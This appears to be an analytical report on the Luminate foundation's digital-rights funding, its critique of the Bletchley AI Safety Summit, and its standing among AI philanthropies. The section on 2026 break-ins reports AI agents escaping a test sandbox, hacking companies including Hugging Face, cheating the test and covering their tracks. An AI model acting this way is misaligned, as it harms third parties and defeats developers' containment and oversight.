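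Luminate has funded one such claimant, The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation that sued Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of internet users in the Netherlands. It alleged that the companies had used cookies to build advertising profiles without valid consent. In December 2021 an Amsterdam court dismissed the case because the foundation had not properly shown that it had the support of the people it claimed to represent. The appeal court reversed this in June 2024 and let the case continue. After nearly four years of litigation, the courts had not yet decided whether Oracle and Salesforce broke the law.

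Luminate also said in its 2023 briefing that it was funding litigation over Meta's data practices, but it did not name the case. It may have been Tanya O'Carroll's claim in London that Meta had to respect her objection to targeted advertising. O'Carroll contributed a quotation to the briefing, and her lawyers came from AWO, the firm that Luminate helped to start, but these links do not show that Luminate paid for the case. O'Carroll settled in March 2025, when Meta agreed to stop using her personal data to target adverts at her. Because the case settled, it produced no judgment that other users could rely on.

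Luminate can also support litigation through other funders. Kindora lists the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital-rights cases across Europe, among Luminate's repeat grantees. *DFF funds 16 new legal actions for digital rights* (Vink, 2026) reports that the fund approved 16 grants worth €500,000 in June 2026. It had received a record 86 applications, about three times as many as in a typical round up to 2024. The average grant of roughly €31,000 might pay for research or the opening stages of a case, but would cover little of the cost of fighting a company prepared to appeal for years.

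### Defending the rules

Campaigners who helped win European data rules now have to defend them. Luminate opposed the Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have relaxed Britain's version of the GDPR. Zoyab called for the bill's withdrawal in the 2023 briefing. Luminate drew on analysis by the Open Rights Group, a former partner, and warned that weaker protection could endanger data-sharing with the EU and cost British businesses more than £1 billion.

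The bill lapsed when the government called the 2024 election, so its failure is little evidence of the campaign's effect. Labour passed its own Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, which kept some of the earlier bill's changes, including looser limits on automated decisions.

Open Rights Group (2025) has since argued that Meta's advertising system consistently enables disinformation, voter suppression and fraud, regardless of the company's policies. It proposed making profiling opt-in. Everyone else would see adverts matched to what they were looking at, within a broad geographical area. This would go further than O'Carroll's settlement because users would not have to object one by one.

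The EU also began to retreat in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would loosen parts of the GDPR and delay some duties under the AI Act. The proposal threatens Luminate's main reason for working in Europe. The European AI & Society Fund plans grants up to 2030 for advocates who can influence policy and hold companies to account. The grants would prepare groups for a long argument over European rules, but they are not a campaign against the omnibus itself.

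People vs Big Tech, a network of campaign groups whose demands Luminate publicised in 2023, has concentrated on enforcement. It took up the Commission's December 2025 fine against X, the first under the DSA. YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026) includes a poll of 1,081 French adults conducted for the network in January 2026. The introduction to the question described the fine as punishment for breaking EU "data privacy and transparency laws". The case was about transparency but not privacy, and mentioning privacy may have made respondents more sympathetic to the Commission.

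### Frances Haugen and the charge of hidden influence

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, released a large collection of internal documents and accused the company of putting profit before safety. That October, Politico reported that Pierre Omidyar was helping to fund the network supporting her, and that Luminate was handling her press and government relations in Europe. At the time, Haugen was giving evidence to British lawmakers on the bill that became the Online Safety Act.

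The journalist Glenn Greenwald saw this as a billionaire steering a campaign for censorship. In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, he argued that a few like-minded donors were paying for most of the effort to control political speech online and that, however good their intentions, they would end up deciding what other people could say.

Haugen told The New York Times that she had her own money from Bitcoin and relied on Omidyar-backed groups only for travel and similar expenses. The newspaper also found that donors, including those groups, were paying the communications firm behind her media campaign. The two accounts are compatible because Haugen was talking about her personal costs, while Greenwald was mainly concerned with the publicity. The documents were Facebook's own, so their contents could be judged separately from who paid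 to promote them.

Greenwald co-founded The Intercept, a news site that Omidyar financed almost entirely, and spent years there attacking causes that Omidyar supported. He said Omidyar never interfered, but complained that editors with well-paid jobs learned to please their only important backer without being told to. That is plausible, and it would apply to any campaign group that depends on Luminate. But Greenwald had left after a dispute with those editors over an article about Joe Biden, and his long career at the site is evidence that a grantee could defy Omidyar and keep the money.

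The censorship charge is stronger against some of Luminate's aims than others. Ekō's tests concerned paid adverts that called for violence and broke the platforms' own rules, and refusing such adverts restricts speech only slightly. Luminate also wants to stop algorithms promoting "harmful" content, a term that covers a lot of lawful speech. Platforms could leave such posts up and still sharply reduce how many people see them. Somebody would have to decide which posts counted as harmful, and Luminate does not specify who in its short statement of aims.

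Critics have also traced funding beyond Luminate. InfluenceWatch's *Reset*, a profile on a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists Reset as a donor to the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation. Reset's connection to Luminate was public from the start, but a publisher unhappy with its rating would have had to follow the index's funding back through Reset and Luminate to reach the Omidyars.

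## Luminate's view of AI risk and its place among AI funders

Luminate's European campaigns treat AI mainly as something that makes social media more harmful. In November 2023 this put the foundation at odds with the British government, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that month. The summit was about frontier AI, the most capable general AI models of the day. The main worries were that people might misuse these models or lose control of them, and Luminate thought this was the wrong place to start.

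### "Frontline, not frontier"

Luminate released *Addressing AI Safety immediately* (2023), the briefing that publicised Ekō's advert test, on the day the summit opened. Luminate objected to both the summit's subject and its short guest list, and the briefing's slogan, "frontline, not frontier", was partly about who should define safety. Luminate wanted civil society and ordinary citizens at the centre of the discussion, and human rights standards built into the systems that companies were already selling.

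The briefing then argued that governments should start by enforcing data protection law. Luminate saw generative AI as an extension of Meta's existing business, in which the company gathers data about its users and trains algorithms on it to keep them engaged. Both steps depend on personal data, so the GDPR could serve as a "first line of defense". This would let regulators act at once, without agreeing on how powerful future models will be. But Tisné had argued three years earlier that the GDPR coped badly with harm from systems built to maximise engagement.

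Luminate expected elections to be the "first test case for AI safety". The briefing counted nearly 65 major elections in 2024, in countries with more than a quarter of the world's people. It also noted that at least 16 countries had used generative AI in the previous year to discredit opponents or sway debate. Luminate feared that the technology would make false content cheap to produce and that social media feeds would spread it.

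Finally, Luminate wanted to stop companies from setting the agenda. It cited research by Rootcause, which had examined 30,000 YouTube videos and 1,000 British and EU news articles from May 2023. Journalists quoted corporate figures most often, and no one from civil society was among the 20 most quoted. Tanya O'Carroll, who was then suing Meta, complained in the briefing that companies were warning of a runaway train while driving it.

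The research supports the complaint about access, at least for that month. It doesn't show that the warnings were wrong, since a company can have selfish reasons for talking about a real danger.

The briefing was less dismissive of frontier risks than its slogan suggests. King objected to focusing "solely on the distant horizon", and Luminate suggested that reporters ask why the summit wasn't discussing safety rules for both current and "(hypothetical)" frontier models. But Luminate defined frontier AI as models more powerful than any then available, which placed the danger in the future.

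### The reply from Bletchley Park

The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, but noted that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. Several raised the danger of AI interference in elections. Others suggested that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need legal force, which is close to what Luminate's partners wanted.

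This answer is good in principle, since a government can both test a new model for dangerous abilities and punish a company for misusing data. But Luminate's complaint was about priorities, and officials' time is limited. The summit's main agreements were to test the next generation of models before release and to commission a scientific report on frontier AI. Participants discussed present harms sympathetically and referred to work elsewhere, such as the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty.

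Britain gave its new AI Safety Institute a broad remit, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. The UK government also lists civil society leaders among the roughly 150 people who attended, so Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council overstated the problem when he said in Luminate's briefing that civil society was "excluded". Luminate's own complaint about "limited attendance" was fair.

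### Elections in 2024 and break-ins in 2026

Luminate had feared that AI-fuelled disinformation would affect results in the test it chose, and King had warned that it "could decide the future for us". Helming and Marsh found little sign of such an effect, but damage to public trust is harder to detect.

Meanwhile, the risks from frontier AI became less hypothetical. Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) describes how agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment that July, reached the internet, and broke into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

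Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta disclosed a similar case. By September, Anthropic's count had risen to four. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had been too quick to dismiss evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

These incidents were far less serious than the existential threats that Luminate associated with the summit, and OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test. Even so, the models acted outside their developers' control and harmed outsiders. Enforcing data protection law first would probably have done little to prevent this, because the GDPR governs personal data and the problem was a failure to contain the models.

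Luminate's broader distrust of the companies is better supported. Anthropic had left test environments open to the internet through a "misunderstanding" and noticed the intrusions only when it checked after another company's accident. Slabe proposes a new corporate crime to cover preventable harm by AI agents. Luminate had played down this sort of risk, but the proposal would address it through legal accountability for companies, which Luminate favours.

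### Has Luminate changed its view?

There is little sign that Luminate is concerned about loss of control or dangerous AI capabilities. In October 2025, its page about its European team still featured the 2023 briefing, which blamed social media companies for polarisation, surveillance and lost trust. A year later, the Omidyar Group's *What We Do* described Luminate as supporting advocates, creatives, innovators and "survivors of digital harm" who want technology to serve social justice and human rights. This is a clearer commitment to technology than the 2022 mission, but neither page mentions loss of control or dangerous capabilities.

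Luminate now names AI companies, alongside Big Tech and social platforms, as targets of all its work. That includes a developer whose model breaks into another company's systems, so Luminate could fund work on such cases without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is. Its published statements give no indication that it has funded any.

Other groups in the same field have taken different positions. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks extreme claims about superintelligence weaken the governance of AI. The AI Now Institute, another group whose research Luminate recommended in 2023, is harsher, arguing that the people who talk most about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

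The argument continued after the summer's break-ins. In September, the Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accused Big Tech of pushing "extinction narratives" while announcing grants for reporting on AI's current effects. The accusation may be right about the companies' motives, but companies had by then admitted to real failures of control, which are also a current effect of AI.

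### Three Omidyar organisations

Outsiders sometimes mix up Luminate's sister organisations. For example, Fortune (2025) described the AI Collaborative as part of Omidyar Network. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, called Michele Jawando the chief executive of "Omidyar Group", although she leads Omidyar Network. The Omidyar Group says its organisations operate independently.

Hui's counterpart at Omidyar Network is Jawando, a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive who was due to take over in April 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by Action News Jax. Her predecessor, Mike Kubzansky, had led the organization since 2018.

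Luminate's work overlaps a good deal with Omidyar Network's. Omidyar Network funds policy ideas and campaigns on privacy, competition, safety and workers' rights in the United States and Europe. It also invests in businesses for profit, as Luminate once did. Omidyar Network (2026) reports more than $1.9 billion in commitments so far across all its causes, not only AI. Its board chair, Pat Christen, appears to be the Patricia Christen who has also chaired or vice-chaired Luminate's US foundation.

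Their dealings with AI companies can be very different. Mike Kubzansky led a group of philanthropic investors that put money into Anthropic in 2024, while he was running Omidyar Network, according to the Milken Institute's page about him. He has since left Omidyar Network to build a new organisation for AI investment "for the public good". Philanthropic investors like these may hope to influence a company from inside, and they also profit when it grows. Luminate, by contrast, aims to challenge the power of companies like Anthropic.

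Tisné, a former vice president of Luminate, has led the AI Collaborative since November 2023, according to geopolitique.eu. InfluenceWatch's *AI Collaborative*, a profile from a conservative critic, reports that the organisation began that year with $30 million from Omidyar Network. Paris Peace Forum's *Martin Tisné* describes its purpose roughly as helping to regulate AI according to democratic values and giving the public a say. The Omidyar Group now lists a "Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest", which is probably the same body under a new name.

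The AI Collaborative also helps fund AI that other people will build. In February 2025 it joined the French government and others in launching Current AI, a foundation that Tisné founded and chairs. Fortune reported an initial $400 million and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI (2025) promises open tools and proper auditing, which would suit Luminate. But its "core partners" include Google and Salesforce. Luminate had complained in 2023 about giving such companies too large a role, and it had funded the Dutch court case against Salesforce.

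### Coalitions and their money

American foundations have made two large joint pledges for AI in the public interest. The first, in 2023, was worth $200 million and was backed by the Biden White House. Ten foundations launched the second, Humanity AI, in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. Both coalitions list Omidyar Network, but not Luminate, as a member.

Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) lists the other members of Humanity AI as the Mellon, Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. They chose democracy, education, culture, work and security as their five subjects. The announcement's examples for security are driverless cars and automated lending decisions, so even this subject leans towards harms that people already face. AI Now was an early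 grantee, according to Cheddar.

Luminate is probably absent from Humanity AI because of geography more than disagreement. Humanity AI supports work based in the United States, while Luminate's programmes are elsewhere. In Europe, Luminate has joined the AI Collaborative and nine other foundations in backing the European AI & Society Fund's Breakthrough Initiative.

| Funding | Sum | What the sum represents | Period | Omidyar participant |
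|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 foundation pledge | $200m | Pledge | Announced 2023 | Omidyar Network |
| Current AI | $400m | Initial endowment | Announced February 2025 | AI Collaborative |
| Humanity AI | $500m | Pledge | Five years from 2025 | Omidyar Network |
| Humanity AI open call | $10m | Grants on offer, from the coalition's funds | Applications due October 2026 | Omidyar Network |
| Breakthrough Initiative | Over €5m | Joint funding | Announced by June 2025 | Luminate and AI Collaborative |
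| Luminate Foundation, all subjects | $22.5m | Grants paid | 2024 | Luminate |

Adding these pledges together would be a mistake, because a foundation may count one grant towards two pledges, and a pledge may include money that the foundation would have spent anyway. Much of Humanity AI's $500 million will come through its members' separate grant programmes, and only part will go into a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. The open call for community-led projects that Humanity AI (2026) announced in September amounts to 2 per cent of the $500 million. It covers education, work and culture, but not democracy or security.

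If split evenly across years and members, Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, or $10 million for each founding member. Luminate's US foundation gave away more than $20 million in 2024, though that total covered all its work, not only AI, and its balance was shrinking. Luminate is therefore a substantial funder by the standards of this field, though it does not belong to the best-known coalitions.

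Some large donors who talk about AI and the public interest want to spread the use of AI, while Luminate mostly pays people to constrain it. Cheddar reports that the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, on AI tools for people such as public defenders and social workers.

### Funders of work on catastrophic risk

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, starts from the concern that Luminate set aside at Bletchley, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has long been a leading funder of research on keeping advanced AI under control, and it also funds policy work on catastrophic risk. The argument for this work is that a disaster could harm so many people that even a small chance of preventing one is worth a great deal. Luminate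 bases its case on the harm companies are already doing to identifiable people, and on laws that courts can apply now.

The two approaches also build different skills. Luminate's partners know how to bring a data protection claim or show that a platform accepts illegal adverts. Few of them could have reconstructed what hundreds of AI agents did during the Hugging Face attack, a task that required technical groups like METR and Redwood. But publishing a technical report doesn't get a victim compensated or a company fined, so the findings are more useful if lawyers and regulators can use them.

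The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because it is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its three programmes cover medical research, "AI Resilience" and civil society. The AI Resilience programme pays for technical ways to reduce AI's risks, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the board in September 2026. The civil society programme is meant to help communities benefit from AI, and it could fund charities that might otherwise criticise OpenAI.

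Luminate's old warning about companies setting the agenda is persuasive here. A safety grant from the OpenAI Foundation can pay for good research, but a group that depends on one has a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI. Luminate's money comes from eBay, so its partners do not face that particular conflict.

Some organisations are now trying to work on both kinds of risk. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which launched in 2026, has more than 50 members and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for warning about extreme risks, and Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty campaigns for people to control their own data.
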